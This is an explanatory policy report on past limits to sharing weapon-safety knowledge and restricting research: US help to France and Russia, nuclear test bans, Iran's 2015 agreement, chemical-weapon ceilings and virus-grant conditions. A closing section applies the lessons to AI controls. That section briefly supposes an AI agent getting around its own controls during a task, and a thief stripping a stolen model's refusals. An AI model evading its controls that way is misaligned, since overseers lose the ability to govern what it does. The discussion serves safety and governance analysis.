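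Russia received the most help with warhead safety from the United States. Directors of the American and Russian weapons laboratories visited one another's sites in 1992, and in December 1994 their governments signed the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange agreement. It let scientists exchange unclassified technical information on subjects such as the safe storage and dismantling of warheads. The scientists agreed on security guidelines beforehand and discussed procedures and general techniques, not specific designs. Some of the work concerned ways to verify disarmament without revealing what was inside a warhead.

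Four cases with the same donor aren't enough to show how much trust matters. Russia in the 1990s was also poor, fairly friendly and eager for American money, which might explain the cooperation even without a special bond between scientists. The theory is more useful for explaining the other cases. In 1962 the United States gave the idea of the locks to its main enemy, yet forty years later it withheld them from Pakistan, by then a partner in the war in Afghanistan. Political friendliness alone would predict the reverse.

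### Three objections to sharing

Critics worry that help with safety rewards countries for building nuclear weapons. A government that expects help after its first test has less reason to hold back, and the help looks like acceptance of its nuclear status. *Managing Nuclear Proliferation* (Feaver and Niou, 1996) treats this as a trade-off between discouraging new arsenals and making existing ones less dangerous. There is also a legal question, because Pakistan tested too late to count as a nuclear-weapon state under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. American lawyers therefore had to consider whether help with its warheads would violate Article I.

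Sharing safety devices could reward countries for building nuclear weapons. The usual reply is that governments build them because of their enemies, not to get help with safety. This seems right for Pakistan, which built its arsenal because of India and came under American sanctions after its tests. A donor can also reduce the reward by keeping the help quiet and limiting it to dangers that threaten other countries. But nobody has measured the effect on later proliferators, who may be influenced by how others were treated.

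The seat-belt argument is that recipients may respond to safety devices by taking more risks, which economists call risk compensation. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that drivers in cars with compulsory safety equipment drove less carefully, which cancelled much of the benefit and endangered pedestrians. A government that trusts the locks on its warheads might take them out of storage, mount them on missiles and hand them to officers in the field. Pakistan reportedly kept its warheads apart from their missiles for years. Keeping an unlocked weapon disassembled in a vault may well be safer than keeping a locked one ready to fire.

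Later research on actual seat belts has been more favorable. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav (2003) found little sign that American drivers became more reckless when states made belts compulsory. The nuclear evidence is thin and ambiguous. Permissive action links (PALs), the coded locks on nuclear weapons, helped the United States keep thousands of weapons in Europe alongside allied forces, but many of those weapons were there before the locks.

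The strength of the argument depends on how the recipient already deploys its weapons. The Soviet Union had missiles ready to launch in 1962, so a lock could only help. If a country stores its warheads in pieces, a donor can help guard the storage sites instead of supplying locks, which makes storage more attractive without making deployment easier.

The third objection is that a donor may expose its own weak points, because someone who knows how a lock works is closer to defeating it. The donor can avoid most of this risk by sharing only the principle or an outdated generation of the device. But that works poorly when the recipient needs a modern device and can't build one unaided, which is when outside help would add the most.

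### Safety talks with the French

Secret American help to France, which is not among Ding's four cases, left the longest documentary record of a limit on such sharing. France exploded its first nuclear bomb in 1960, and a 1964 presidential order forbade American assistance to its nuclear weapons programme. President Richard Nixon reversed the policy because he wanted better relations with France and thought a stronger French force would help against the Soviet Union.

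The public learned of this in 1989 from *The Covert French Connection*, an article by Richard Ullman, a Princeton political scientist who had interviewed more than 100 former officials. The Wilson Center's *U.S. Secret Assistance to the French Nuclear Program, 1969-1975*, a collection of declassified documents edited by William Burr, confirms most of Ullman's account. It also shows that Nixon made the basic decision in 1970, three years earlier than Ullman's sources remembered.

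In March 1971 Nixon approved limited help for France with missiles and nuclear safety. *National Security Decision Memorandum 103, 'Military Cooperation with France'* (Wilson Center Digital Archive, 1971) barred missile help that would "provide France with a distinct new capability". In practice the Americans would make existing French missiles more reliable but not help to develop new ones. The safety talks caused much less argument in Washington, partly because American officials expected to learn something about the French arsenal.

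American law already distinguished Restricted Data, which covers the design of nuclear weapons, from Formerly Restricted Data, which includes information on their safety and storage. Secretary of State Rogers's instructions for the safety talks, *Military Relations with France* (1971), ruled out sharing either, which left little to discuss. According to the Wilson Center collection, the Americans could explain the principles of permissive action links (PALs) but not the details.

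The wording soon loosened. One document from December 1971 suggested that the Americans would disclose some details of Formerly Restricted Data after all. According to *Status Report on Proposed Nuclear Safety Talks with the French*, by May 1972 a State Department official, Handyside, was telling a British diplomat that the talks would include no Restricted Data that the French did not already have. To apply this weaker rule, an American negotiator had to know what the French knew.

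The talks went well but may not have mattered much. Spiers (1973), in *US – French Military Cooperation*, reported that French safety practice was on a par with American practice. A year later, a Pentagon aide noted that French political leaders did not find the work on safety and warhead handling "particularly valuable", according to the Office of the Historian's *France, 1973–1976*, a volume of American diplomatic records. The leaders valued the help with missiles, which had saved them time and money, and wanted more of it.

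### Negative guidance

In 1972 the French asked for help with their next generation of missiles and with making warheads smaller. The 1971 limit depended on distinguishing existing missiles from new ones, and the negotiators were soon discussing where to draw the line. Early in 1973 the outgoing defence secretary, Melvin Laird, told Nixon that the programme had reached its limits and that the White House had to decide whether to go further. In March Nixon added four subjects to the programme, including ways to harden missiles against nuclear explosions and intelligence on Soviet missile defences.

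That August Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, met the French defence minister, Robert Galley, in California. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation* records how Kissinger proposed to handle subjects on which he could not legally give information. The French would describe what they were doing, and the Americans could say "That's the wrong way." He compared it to a seminar in which the French presented three possibilities and heard what was wrong with each.

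Officials called this negative guidance, and Burr (2011), in *The French Bomb, with Secret U.S. Help*, likens it to twenty questions. The Atomic Energy Act regulated the transfer of weapon information, and Kissinger thought that criticizing French ideas did not count as a transfer and so needed no consent from Congress. But if an expert rules out two of three designs, the French know which one to pursue and can skip testing the others. Even a one-word answer is more useful when the question is well chosen, as Galley's was when he asked how to choose between two kinds of trigger for a warhead.

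The Americans weren't trying to make France safer at this point. The Office of the Historian's records also include a planning meeting from two weeks earlier, in which Kissinger said he wanted to use France to break up European unity and would give Galley only "tidbits". John Foster, the Pentagon's former head of research, warned him that the French turned even careful remarks into "an implied commitment".

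### What held the limit and what wore it down

For the next two years negative guidance on warheads seems to have made no progress. Relations worsened over the Middle East war of October 1973, and at the end of 1974 a Pentagon official described the new subjects as "essentially dormant". When the French sent a new list in January 1975, Kissinger told President Gerald Ford in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs* that it went "far beyond" the current help. He advised Ford to leave out anything that needed approval from Congress, including warhead design. In November an American official told a French visitor that Washington had not authorised help with the trigger because of the Atomic Energy Act, according to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Meeting with M. Conze of France, November 24, 1975*.

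The law affected even people who were looking for ways around it, because asking Congress would have made the programme public. Kissinger also slowed the programme because he wanted leverage over France. He required his deputy or a senior aide to approve every meeting, and told the defence secretary that they should "dribble this out". This restraint was less dependable than the law, since it would have disappeared as soon as he wanted something from Paris.

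Meanwhile, the word "safety" came to cover more. In June 1975 Kissinger passed on Ford's order, in *National Security Decision Memorandum 299*, to expand the nuclear safety programme to include underground testing. This had a safety rationale, because France had tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and Washington wanted all later French tests to be underground, where they would spread much less fallout. But the order also let the United States provide technology that would "improve the efficacy" of the French test programme, though it still barred the United States from sharing Restricted Data or testing French devices. With presidential approval at every step, a programme that had begun with the principles of coded locks was now helping France to test bombs.

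Lower-level officials sometimes acted before they had permission. Around the end of 1974, the Pentagon accepted samples of French materials for re-entry vehicles, the shells that protect warheads as they descend. It hoped to get permission to expose them to a nuclear explosion in Nevada, but Ford's 1975 guidance excluded such tests. The Pentagon then proposed to expose the samples anyway, in a test that October, without telling the French.

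Lodal and Sonnenfeldt, in *Memorandum From Jan Lodal of the National Security Council Staff*, recommended approval on condition that no results reached France. They recognized that this condition was weak, because the French needed only a simple confirmation that the material was acceptable, and an "overenthusiastic" member of the Pentagon's staff could give it. They judged the risk small because the leak would probably never become public. Secrecy would spare the administration embarrassment, but France would still have the information.

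Kissinger initialled his approval and wrote "See me" beside it. The following May, Donald Rumsfeld, by then defence secretary, suggested that Ford not tell the French president about "the nuclear materials test", which was probably this one, until officials had reviewed the whole programme. Ford replied that he would go ahead, so the French may have learned the secret from him, without an overenthusiastic official revealing it. The Office of the Historian's *France, 1973–1976* says that its editors found no final version of the review.

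Written rules worked better for computers than for conversations about weapon design. After encouraging signals from Kissinger and the Pentagon, the French ordered an advanced American computer for designing weapons. Officials at the State Department, the Commerce Department and the government's energy research agency held up the export licence because a 1964 order plainly forbade the sale. IBM, whose own sales the government had blocked under the same policy, also complained. The rule was specific, three agencies outside the secret programme had to apply it, and a competitor had a reason to watch for exceptions, whereas nobody outside the programme could have noticed a remark about triggers at a meeting.

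Ullman reported that the French eventually received negative guidance on their warheads. The documents through 1975 don't show when this happened or who approved it, although WMD Junction's *US-French Nuclear Cooperation* notes that former French president Valéry Giscard d'Estaing mentioned the technique in his memoirs. Ullman's interviewees admitted that nobody really knew what scientists told one another over lunch and dinner once they had permission to talk.

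The arrangement's legality is also disputed. Ullman thought it had "almost certainly" broken American law, although he accepted that most exchanges avoided weapon design. The American government replied that the cooperation rested on a 1961 agreement with France and had always been lawful, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Shared A-Secrets With France*. A 1985 amendment extended that agreement to the "safety, security and reliability" of nuclear activities. Reliability fits poorly with the other two, since a more reliable weapon is a better weapon. The French defence ministry acknowledged the help but said that its deterrent did not depend on foreign technology (Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1989)).

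The Atlantic Council notes that, as far as the public record shows, Washington never gave France a warhead design, so the limit held in its narrowest sense. It was much less successful at keeping American expertise out of French weapons, which was the purpose of the 1964 policy. The stakes were lower than they would have been elsewhere because France was an ally that already had the bomb, so American help improved an existing arsenal.

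### A permissive action link for AI

Some officials have asked for a "permissive action link for AI", a control that would keep a powerful system from acting until an authorised person approved. Rival governments could share the idea much as the United States shared the early locks with the Soviet Union. A rule that two people must approve access to a model's weights, or a procedure for shutting down an AI agent, can be written in a few pages without revealing anything about how to train a model. Bucknall and colleagues gave their lowest risk ratings to written protocols of this kind.

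A control that developers train into a model is closer to a modern permissive action link (PAL). Developers may have to explain their training data and methods to show why it works, and a partner will probably need help to reproduce it. Ding's theory suggests that such sharing depends on researchers who already know and trust one another, so governments would have to support those contacts years in advance.

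The risk of negative guidance, which means telling others what does not work, is perhaps the most useful warning for AI researchers. Partners may agree to keep their methods secret and still comment on each other's work, and a remark such as "we tried that and it failed" can save a rival months of computing. A list of forbidden documents would not prevent this, so the partners would need rules on what reviewers may say and some record of the conversations.

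AI also has no equivalent of Restricted Data. American law had defined that category decades before the talks with France, and even officials who had never heard of the secret programme knew how to apply it. Much of the sensitive knowledge about AI belongs to companies and has no agreed classification, so the partners would have to write their own definitions and find someone independent to enforce them.

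The comparison is weakest once someone has stolen the system. A thief who guesses wrong on a warhead's lock may destroy the weapon, but a thief with a model's weights can make as many copies as he likes and keep trying until the refusals are gone. A lock in the chips that run the model would be harder to remove, but the thief could use other chips. Unlike a warhead, an AI agent with access to software tools might also find a way around its own controls while pursuing its task.

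Training a model to obey its operator makes it more useful for almost everything, whereas a lock doesn't make a bomb more powerful. The argument that safety devices such as seat belts encourage people to take more risks is therefore stronger for AI. A company that trusts its controls has a commercial reason to give its agents more access and less supervision, and its competitors have a reason to follow. A government that shares a control could ask for limits on deployment in return, such as a promise not to connect the system to weapons or power grids. It should get that promise first, because it can't take the knowledge back.

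## How have treaties limited research itself?

The rules on American help to France governed what officials could tell an ally. A few agreements go further and restrict the research a country's own scientists may do. A funder can attach conditions to a grant, but a government that pays for its own research is bound only by its laws and its agreements with other governments. Such agreements have limited warhead safety tests, peaceful nuclear explosions, Iran's nuclear research and defensive work with nerve agents.

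### Safety experiments during a test moratorium

A warhead's conventional explosive surrounds the plutonium and squeezes it from all sides at once. If a crash sets off the explosive at a single point, the squeeze is lopsided, and in a safe design the plutonium releases almost no nuclear energy. Designers call this one-point safety. In most early bombs they achieved it by keeping the plutonium and the explosive apart. That became difficult after 1955, when the United States began testing "boosted" designs, which use a little hydrogen gas to increase the explosion, allowing smaller warheads.

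Computers of the time could not predict whether a boosted design was one-point safe, so the laboratories had to test it. *Hydronuclear Experiments* (Thorn and Westervelt, 1987), a history written at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, reported that more than a third of the laboratory's 29 tests of boosted designs between 1955 and 1957 were safety tests.

The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons on 31 October 1958, and the Soviet Union joined the moratorium after two more tests. In June 1959 two Los Alamos designers warned that the result of an accidental detonation seemed to depend on where in the explosive it began, so weapons that had passed a safety test might still be unsafe. The warning raised doubts about four systems already in service, and the military halted some production and restricted handling.

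Los Alamos proposed checking the weapons without a nuclear explosion, using hydronuclear experiments. In these, scientists fire a warhead's explosive around much less fissile material than a bomb needs. The Los Alamos scientists began with too little for any reaction, then added small amounts until they detected a reaction that multiplied but could not sustain itself. From this they could estimate how the full weapon would behave.

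No experiment was allowed to release more nuclear energy than one pound of high explosive. President Eisenhower approved the plan at the end of 1959, and the government ruled that the work was "not a nuclear weapon test". Los Alamos carried out 35 experiments, with the first series 50 to 100 feet underground. Most released the equivalent of a hundredth of a pound or less, and the largest four-tenths of a pound.

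Nobody outside the American government checked the limit, and the programme received little notice until Eisenhower's science adviser described it in a 1976 memoir. Before the experiments began, Norris Bradbury, the laboratory's director, insisted that the president understand their full implications, because laboratory staff had to believe that the work was "honest and consistent with established national policy". The limit held until the Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961, when the United States ended the experiments and prepared to resume its own tests.

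The experiments probably prevented a disaster. Los Alamos modified one weapon because of them, and bombs of that type later fell on Palomares in Spain. Thorn and Westervelt estimated that without the change, the chance of a significant nuclear explosion there would have been more than a thousand times greater. A safety change to another weapon was delayed because the safer version needed a full test.

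### Why a safety test teaches design

To learn whether a warhead is safe, scientists must learn how its plutonium behaves under compression, which designers also need to know. After the most urgent experiments, Los Alamos used the same technique to measure how fissile metals respond to extreme pressure. The safety calculations had failed partly because such data were poor, and better data would improve any other calculation that relied on them.

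Less than a year into the moratorium, much of the laboratory's testing staff had moved to other jobs. The safety programme brought together a new team, and Thorn and Westervelt credited the programme with restoring some of the laboratory's ability to resume testing in 1961.

They also wrote that the overlap is limited. Hydronuclear experiments contribute "essentially nothing to the design of new boosted weapons", because boosting begins only after a weapon has released far more energy than these experiments do. Designers learn much more from a larger safety test, such as a full-yield test of a warhead rebuilt around insensitive explosive.

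Thorn and Westervelt concluded that a country relying on nuclear weapons can get into serious trouble under a test ban. Both had an interest in testing, but their example is strong. It applies mainly to countries that keep changing their warheads, because the 1959 crisis arose from new designs that had entered service before anyone understood them.

### Fifteen tests

In 1992 Congress debated how to stop nuclear testing without leaving unsafe weapons in the stockpile. One Senate committee proposed allowing any test that the president certified as necessary for safety. Senator Johnston, who defended this approach, told the Senate he understood that four or five tests were planned that year, all but one for safety. By that count, a rule based on purpose alone would have cancelled one test.

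Senator Hatfield's alternative, printed in the Congressional Record, was much tighter. As introduced, it stopped tests until July 1993, then allowed at most five in each reporting period and 15 in total. Each had to involve a warhead fitted with one of three safety features: insensitive high explosive, a plutonium core that could survive a fire, or an improved system against accidental detonation. The president could also request one reliability test per period, which Congress could block, and could give Britain one of the permitted tests. All testing would end on 30 September 1996.

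The final law kept the limit of 15 tests and the end date, although tests by other countries could reopen the question. *The Decision to End U.S. Nuclear Testing* (von Hippel, 2019) reports that in spring 1993 the laboratories asked for all 15 tests, six for each of the two design laboratories and three for Britain. One of the officials who presented the list said it included tests to improve performance margins, make warheads easier to manufacture, fill gaps in basic physics and study devices that other countries might build.

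The only new safety feature on the list was insensitive explosive for submarine warheads, which the Navy had already vetoed because heavier warheads would shorten the missiles' range. The laboratories also do not seem to have had specific doubts about any weapon's reliability. Von Hippel attended the meeting as an outside critic, and he and a retired weapon designer challenged the justifications.

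Others at the meeting wanted the tests for political reasons. The physicist Sidney Drell thought the tests would win the laboratory directors' support for a permanent ban. James Schlesinger, a former defence secretary, wanted Britain to be able to test and said that in that case the United States "might as well be hung for a sheep as a lamb" and test too.

Hazel O'Leary, the energy secretary, refused to approve the list. Von Hippel recalls that the head of the third weapons laboratory then suggested the directors could accept her refusal if they received as much money for not testing as for testing. President Clinton sided with O'Leary, and none of the 15 tests took place. The government set up the Stockpile Stewardship Program, which studies warheads with computers, lasers and non-nuclear experiments. The White House guaranteed the weapons programme at least $3.6 billion a year. By 2019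 the weapons budget was well above its Cold War level, though von Hippel doubts that stewardship explains all the growth.

### The argument over zero

Negotiators still had to decide whether a permanent ban would allow very small tests. The American limit had changed repeatedly, from one pound under Eisenhower to the 100 pounds that the Carter administration decided internally to seek in the late 1970s, more than 200 times the largest release at Los Alamos. By 1995 the Clinton administration was considering about four pounds for safety experiments, and the Pentagon wanted 500-ton tests to check reliability, according to the Los Angeles Times (1995). The American standard for one-point safety also uses four pounds, requiring that an accident have less than a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding it.

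The other nuclear powers wanted different thresholds. According to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, Russia and France also wanted to keep low-yield explosions legal, as the United States and Britain did. China wanted to ban any weapon test that released nuclear energy, because it feared that it lacked the technology for the smallest tests. A low limit would have favoured the countries with the best instruments.

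In August 1995 a panel of JASON, a group of scientists who advise the American government, examined the options in *Nuclear Testing* (Drell, Cornwall and colleagues, 1995). It found that a four-pound test requires changes that "drastically alter" the way the warhead implodes, so it reveals little about small changes in performance. Such a test could confirm one-point safety, but the existing weapons did not need that. Tests of around 500 tons would be more useful, but only if they continued indefinitely, which would turn a ban into a threshold treaty.

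The panel answered the Los Alamos argument by saying that earlier problems had mostly come from inadequate design work, which better computers and more than 1,000 past tests had since corrected. But the panel assumed that the United States would stop developing new designs, which would largely eliminate the demand for safety tests.

Eight days later, Clinton announced in *Statement on Comprehensive Nuclear Weapons Test Ban Negotiations* (1995) that he would seek a "zero yield" treaty. The Congressional Record shows that Senator Exon, a sponsor of the 1992 law, also moved that year to strike a programme of hydronuclear experiments from the defence bill. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in September 1996, bans any nuclear explosion.

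But the treaty does not technically define an explosion. The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) explains that the meaning depends on the negotiating record and mutual understanding. American officials list permitted activities, including computer modelling, laser fusion and "subcritical" experiments, in which plutonium never reaches a self-sustaining reaction. There is some dispute over whether Russia thinks the treaty allows tests with yields of up to 100 kilograms.

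The treaty's monitoring network was designed to have 337 facilities, which detect vibrations and sound and sample the air for radioactive particles. Its head said in February 2026 that it can observe explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. Below that, nobody can rule out tiny tests without going to the site, as the National Research Council noted of the Russian and Chinese test sites. Drell and colleagues thought visiting monitors could measure the neutrons from a small test without learning the bomb's design, but inspections can begin only when the treaty enters into force.

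The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has still not entered into force. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, several other states whose ratification is required have not ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The major powers have nevertheless avoided openly acknowledged nuclear explosions since 1996. In October 2025 President Trump ordered a return to testing. American officials accuse China of a secret explosion in June 2020, which China denies, and the treaty organisation found nothing consistent with a nuclear test. Tandon (2026), in *US says will match alleged Chinese low-yield nuclear tests*, reported that Washington was ready to respond at a similar level.

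In March, an American official told senators that the government had not decided what a nuclear testing programme would look like, according to Reuters' *State Dept* (2026). On 30 September the NNSA (2026), the agency that runs the American weapons laboratories, set off a large chemical explosion in Nevada to improve detection of low-yield tests. The explosive sat in a cavity about 300 metres underground, imitating a way of muffling the vibrations, according to Türkiye Gazetesi's *ABD'den nükleer test hamlesi! Yerin 300 metre altında patlattılar*. The newspaper added that Washington had still not clearly said whether it would resume nuclear explosions.

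The nuclear test ban has limited what weapon designers can build with confidence much more than what they can learn. According to *Nuclear Non-Proliferation* (2019), from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, some American laboratory directors think they understand warheads better after two decades of stewardship than they did when they were testing. But the National Research Council expected that countries under a ban could confidently deploy only designs close to those they had already tested.

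### Peaceful explosions

From the late 1950s, American and Soviet engineers proposed using nuclear explosions to dig canals, release natural gas and create underground storage. The Soviet Union carried out more than 100 such explosions. India also called its 1974 test peaceful, although the device relied on the same physics as a bomb.

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1974 to limit underground weapon tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the Hiroshima explosion. An exemption for engineering projects would have let either side test larger weapons by presenting them as such projects. Negotiators tried hard to find a way to permit larger peaceful explosions without benefiting weapon designers. According to the State Department's *Telegram 95986 From the Department of State to the Mission in Geneva*, a 1976 briefing for allies, they found none because nobody could distinguish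 the technology of a peaceful device from that of a weapon.

The Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty of 1976 therefore applied the same limit of 150 kilotons to each peaceful explosion. Engineers could set off several together, up to 1,500 kilotons in total, if the other side could measure each one. The rights of observers increased with the opportunity to cheat:

| Planned total yield | What the other side could do |
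|---|---|
| Below 100 kilotons | Use its own distant monitoring, with data on purpose, place, depth and geology |
| 100–150 kilotons | Send observers to confirm the geology, if both sides agreed |
| Group above 150 kilotons | Send observers to measure each explosion from the speed of its shock wave |
| Group of 500–1,500 kilotons | Also place seismometers on site, to detect a hidden extra explosion |

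The briefing called these rights a breakthrough, because the Soviet Union had never before accepted observers on its own territory for such a purpose.

The *Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty* also forbids any explosion "which does not carry out a peaceful application". An attached statement made that requirement easier to apply by excluding from peaceful applications any test that develops an explosive device, as well as test facilities and instruments associated with such work. Inspectors can recognise equipment that would be useful for studying a weapon but unnecessary for digging a canal, even though they cannot see an engineer's intentions.

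A later protocol tightened the checks, and the treaty took effect in December 1990, according to the State Department's *PNE Treaty*. By then neither country was carrying out peaceful explosions (the last Soviet one was in 1988), so the observers never exercised their rights under the treaty. Compliance with the 150-kiloton limit was checked only from a distance, and the more ambitious arrangements were never tested.

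The 1996 ban removed the distinction between peaceful and military nuclear explosions by covering both. China had wanted to preserve peaceful uses, and Russia also had reservations. The compromise lets a future review conference consider allowing peaceful explosions, but only if every party present agrees. The negotiators could not separate the two technologies, so they gave up the civilian benefits. That was easier because civilian projects had also produced contaminated gas and drawn public opposition.

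### Iran's research under the 2015 agreement

The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action set the most detailed limits on nuclear research. Iran agreed to it in July 2015 with the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, Germany and the European Union, and it took effect in January 2016. It was a political agreement, not a treaty, but the UN Security Council endorsed it.

Iran could operate 5,060 of its oldest centrifuges, the IR-1, for ten years, and could enrich only to 3.67 per cent uranium-235 for 15 years. Those limits would have meant less if Iranian engineers had been free to perfect faster machines, because a small, easily hidden plant could then have made bomb material quickly. The agreement therefore listed the permitted research and forbade everything else. For ten years Iran could test only four newer models with uranium, the IR-4, IR-5, IR-6 and IR-8. It could test the IR-5 only as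 a single machine and the IR-4 in linked groups of no more than ten. After eight and a half years it could begin larger trials of the IR-6 and IR-8, with up to 30 machines each.

Iranian researchers could test centrifuges with uranium only in one pilot plant at Natanz. Welded pipes would remix the enriched and depleted uranium after it left the IR-6 and IR-8 centrifuges, so engineers could measure how well the machines worked without collecting enriched uranium.

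At Arak, Iran had been building a 40-megawatt heavy-water reactor that could have produced enough plutonium for one or two bombs a year. Workers removed its central vessel and filled its openings with concrete. Foreign partners were to help rebuild the reactor with enriched fuel and at most 20 megawatts of power, so that normal operation would not produce weapon-grade plutonium. Iran also agreed to send the spent fuel abroad and not to research reprocessing for 15 years. The alteration was much harder to reverse than leaving the uranium blanket out of a fast reactor.

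The underground plant at Fordow kept 1,044 centrifuges but was barred from enriching uranium for 15 years. Russia was to help convert some of these machines to separate stable isotopes, which are not radioactive and have uses in medicine and industry. The arrangement gave the staff peaceful work but left enrichment machines in a fortified site.

A separate section listed activities that could help to design a bomb. Iran promised not to simulate nuclear explosives on computers or develop explosively driven neutron sources, which can start a chain reaction. It also promised not to develop certain detonation systems or high-speed cameras for studying explosions unless a joint commission approved a non-nuclear use. These promises had no end date. The list reflected Iran's history. According to NTI, Iran's weapons programme before 2003 had made considerable progress in every area except producing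 fissile material.

Inspectors could count and seal centrifuges, and they monitored enrichment with an instrument attached to the pipes. The agreement set a 24-day limit for arranging access to a suspect site, which NTI considered unique. That would rarely be enough time to remove every trace of uranium, but it would be plenty to delete a computer file. In 2017 the head of the IAEA said his agency had limited tools for checking the weapon-related promises, and Russia disputed whether checking them was the agency's job.

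For more than three years the IAEA found Iran within the main limits, apart from small excesses of heavy water. The United States left the agreement in May 2018 and restored its sanctions. Iran stayed within the limits for another year, then abandoned them in stages:

| Date | What Iran did |
|---|---|
| July 2019 | Exceeded the limits on its uranium stockpile and enrichment level |
| September 2019 | Dropped the limits on centrifuge research |
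| November 2019 | Resumed enrichment at Fordow |
| January 2021 | Began enriching to 20 per cent |
| February 2021 | Stopped applying the agreement's extra inspection measures |
| April 2021 | Began enriching to 60 per cent |

The research limits ended 16 months after the American withdrawal. After Iran fed uranium into Fordow's centrifuges, Russia's nuclear company suspended the isotope project because the machines were no longer clean enough. But Iran never put Arak's original reactor into operation, although Iranian officials threatened to restore the old design and the head of the nuclear programme said in 2019 that Iran had secretly bought replacement tubes. Israel bombed the unfinished site in June 2025.

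Meanwhile, Iran's engineers learned to run advanced centrifuges in large numbers. In 2021 France, Germany and the United Kingdom complained that this gain in knowledge was irreversible. A new agreement could have removed the centrifuges, but the engineers would still have known how to build and operate them. By June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed the main enrichment sites, Iran had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. Bombing can destroy machines and kill some of the people who understand them, as Israel's attacks on Iranian scientists did, but it gives inspectors no way to measure how much knowledge remains.

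European governments triggered the return of UN sanctions in September 2025, and in October Iran declared that the 2015 agreement's restrictions had ended. The limits on testing advanced centrifuges would have expired in early 2026 even if everyone had complied. In 2026 Iran still claimed the right to a complete national fuel cycle, and the agreement's limits no longer governed its research.

### A tonne of nerve agent

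Scientists who design gas masks, detectors and antidotes need to test them with real chemical weapon agents. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, bans the use and stockpiling of chemical weapons but lets members make toxic chemicals for peaceful and protective purposes, including such tests, in types and quantities that fit those purposes. It also sets numerical limits on the chemicals on its first schedule, a list of the most dangerous agents with little civilian use, such as sarin, VX and mustard gas.

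| Where the work takes place | Ceiling for first-schedule chemicals |
|---|---|
| Whole country | 1 tonne held at any time, and 1 tonne acquired in a year |
| One main "small-scale facility" | Within the national tonne, using vessels of at most 100 litres each |
| One other site for protective research | 10 kilograms a year |
| Each approved research, medical or pharmaceutical site | 10 kilograms a year |
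| Laboratories doing non-protective research | No declaration if they make less than 100 grams a year |

The main facility also cannot use equipment set up for continuous production, and its larger vessels cannot exceed 500 litres in total. These rules prevent a government from building a factory, running it briefly and describing its small output as research. Members declare how much they make and use each year, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons visit the declared facilities to check the records.

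Research within the ceilings can still be dangerous. A few milligrams of VX can kill a person, so a tonne contains many millions of lethal doses. But Russia declared a military stockpile of about 40,000 tonnes, which is 40,000 times the one-tonne research ceiling. The convention prevents large-scale military preparation while allowing enough material to test protective equipment.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has been less successful against small amounts. In 2018 attackers in Salisbury, England, used a Novichok nerve agent against a former Russian spy. Britain blamed the Russian state, but Russian officials denied it and pointed to Porton Down, a nearby British defence laboratory that does protective research. Legitimate work can make it easier to deflect blame. Syria joined the convention in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but investigators later concluded that its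 air force had used sarin in 2017. Inspectors had found gaps in Syria's declarations, but they could not search for undeclared stocks as freely as they could check declared ones.

The Novichok case also shows why the convention needed a rule about purpose as well as a list. Members added these agents to Schedule 1 in 2019, and the change took effect in 2020, so the schedule's numerical limits did not apply to them in 2018. Using one as a weapon was still illegal, because the general ban covers any toxic chemical intended for harm.

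### Which limits could others check, and which lasted?

| Limit | Could outsiders check it? | After political consent failed |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Poorly, unless negotiators tied it to visible equipment | Governments could keep the label and change the work |
| Quantity | Well for large explosions and declared stocks, poorly for tiny tests | Iran exceeded its uranium limits within 14 months of the American exit |
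| Equipment | Well at declared sites | Iran resumed forbidden work with machines already in place |
| Design | Well at Arak, where inspectors could see the concrete | The physical change outlasted the agreement |

Rules that restrict research by its purpose cover methods that nobody thought to list, but they leave much of the interpretation to the people whose work they restrict. Most of the American nuclear tests planned in 1992 already counted as safety tests. Numerical limits are harder to interpret loosely, but a permitted number can become a target, and the weapons laboratories asked for every test the law allowed. A limit of zero removes that incentive, although it does not help outsiders detect a banned test with a yield of a few pounds of TNT.

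Arak is only one case, and war cut it short, so it cannot show that design limits generally last. Iran also had another route to a bomb through enrichment and may not have wanted the reactor badly enough to rebuild it. Still, restarting Fordow required little more than feeding uranium into existing machines, while restoring Arak would have required a new reactor vessel.

A limit also lasted longer when the people it restricted had something to lose by breaking it. American weapons laboratories received new research facilities and a protected budget in exchange for giving up tests. When China tested in October 1993, three months after Clinton had threatened to respond to such a test with American ones, the United States did not resume testing. Von Hippel, who worked in the White House by then, argued that resuming would bring Russian and British tests and damage the effort to extend the Non-Proliferation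 Treaty. Iran accepted limits in exchange for relief from sanctions, which the United States withdrew in 2018 while Iran was still complying.

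## What happens when a funder writes the limit into the grant?

Iran's centrifuge engineers worked for the government that had accepted the limits, so no foreign government could cut their budget when the nuclear agreement collapsed. A research funder chooses the project, writes the conditions and can stop paying, so its limits ought to be easier to enforce than a treaty's. The fullest record of such limits comes from American funding of virus research, where enforcement was slow and confused.

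The most disputed part of that research is gain-of-function work, in which scientists give a virus or other microbe a new or stronger ability. They may do this to learn which viruses in wild animals could infect people, so that doctors can prepare. But an altered virus that spreads more easily or causes worse disease could start an outbreak if it escaped or someone stole it.

### A tenfold tripwire

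In May 2014 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, awarded EcoHealth Alliance a five-year grant to study the risk that bat coronaviruses would spread to people. EcoHealth, a non-profit organisation in New York, passed part of the money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China, which carried out the experiments that later caused the dispute.

That October the White House paused new federal funding for gain-of-function projects that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more able to spread through the air, in mammals. (SARS and MERS are caused by coronaviruses.) In May 2016 NIH's infectious disease institute read EcoHealth's latest annual report and asked whether the pause applied.

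EcoHealth answered that it planned to make hybrids of natural coronaviruses and thought the hybrids were highly unlikely to cause disease. It offered to stop and report if a hybrid grew much better than expected, or if one grew more efficiently in cells from human airways. NIH agreed that the pause did not apply and made the first of these two commitments a condition of the grant.

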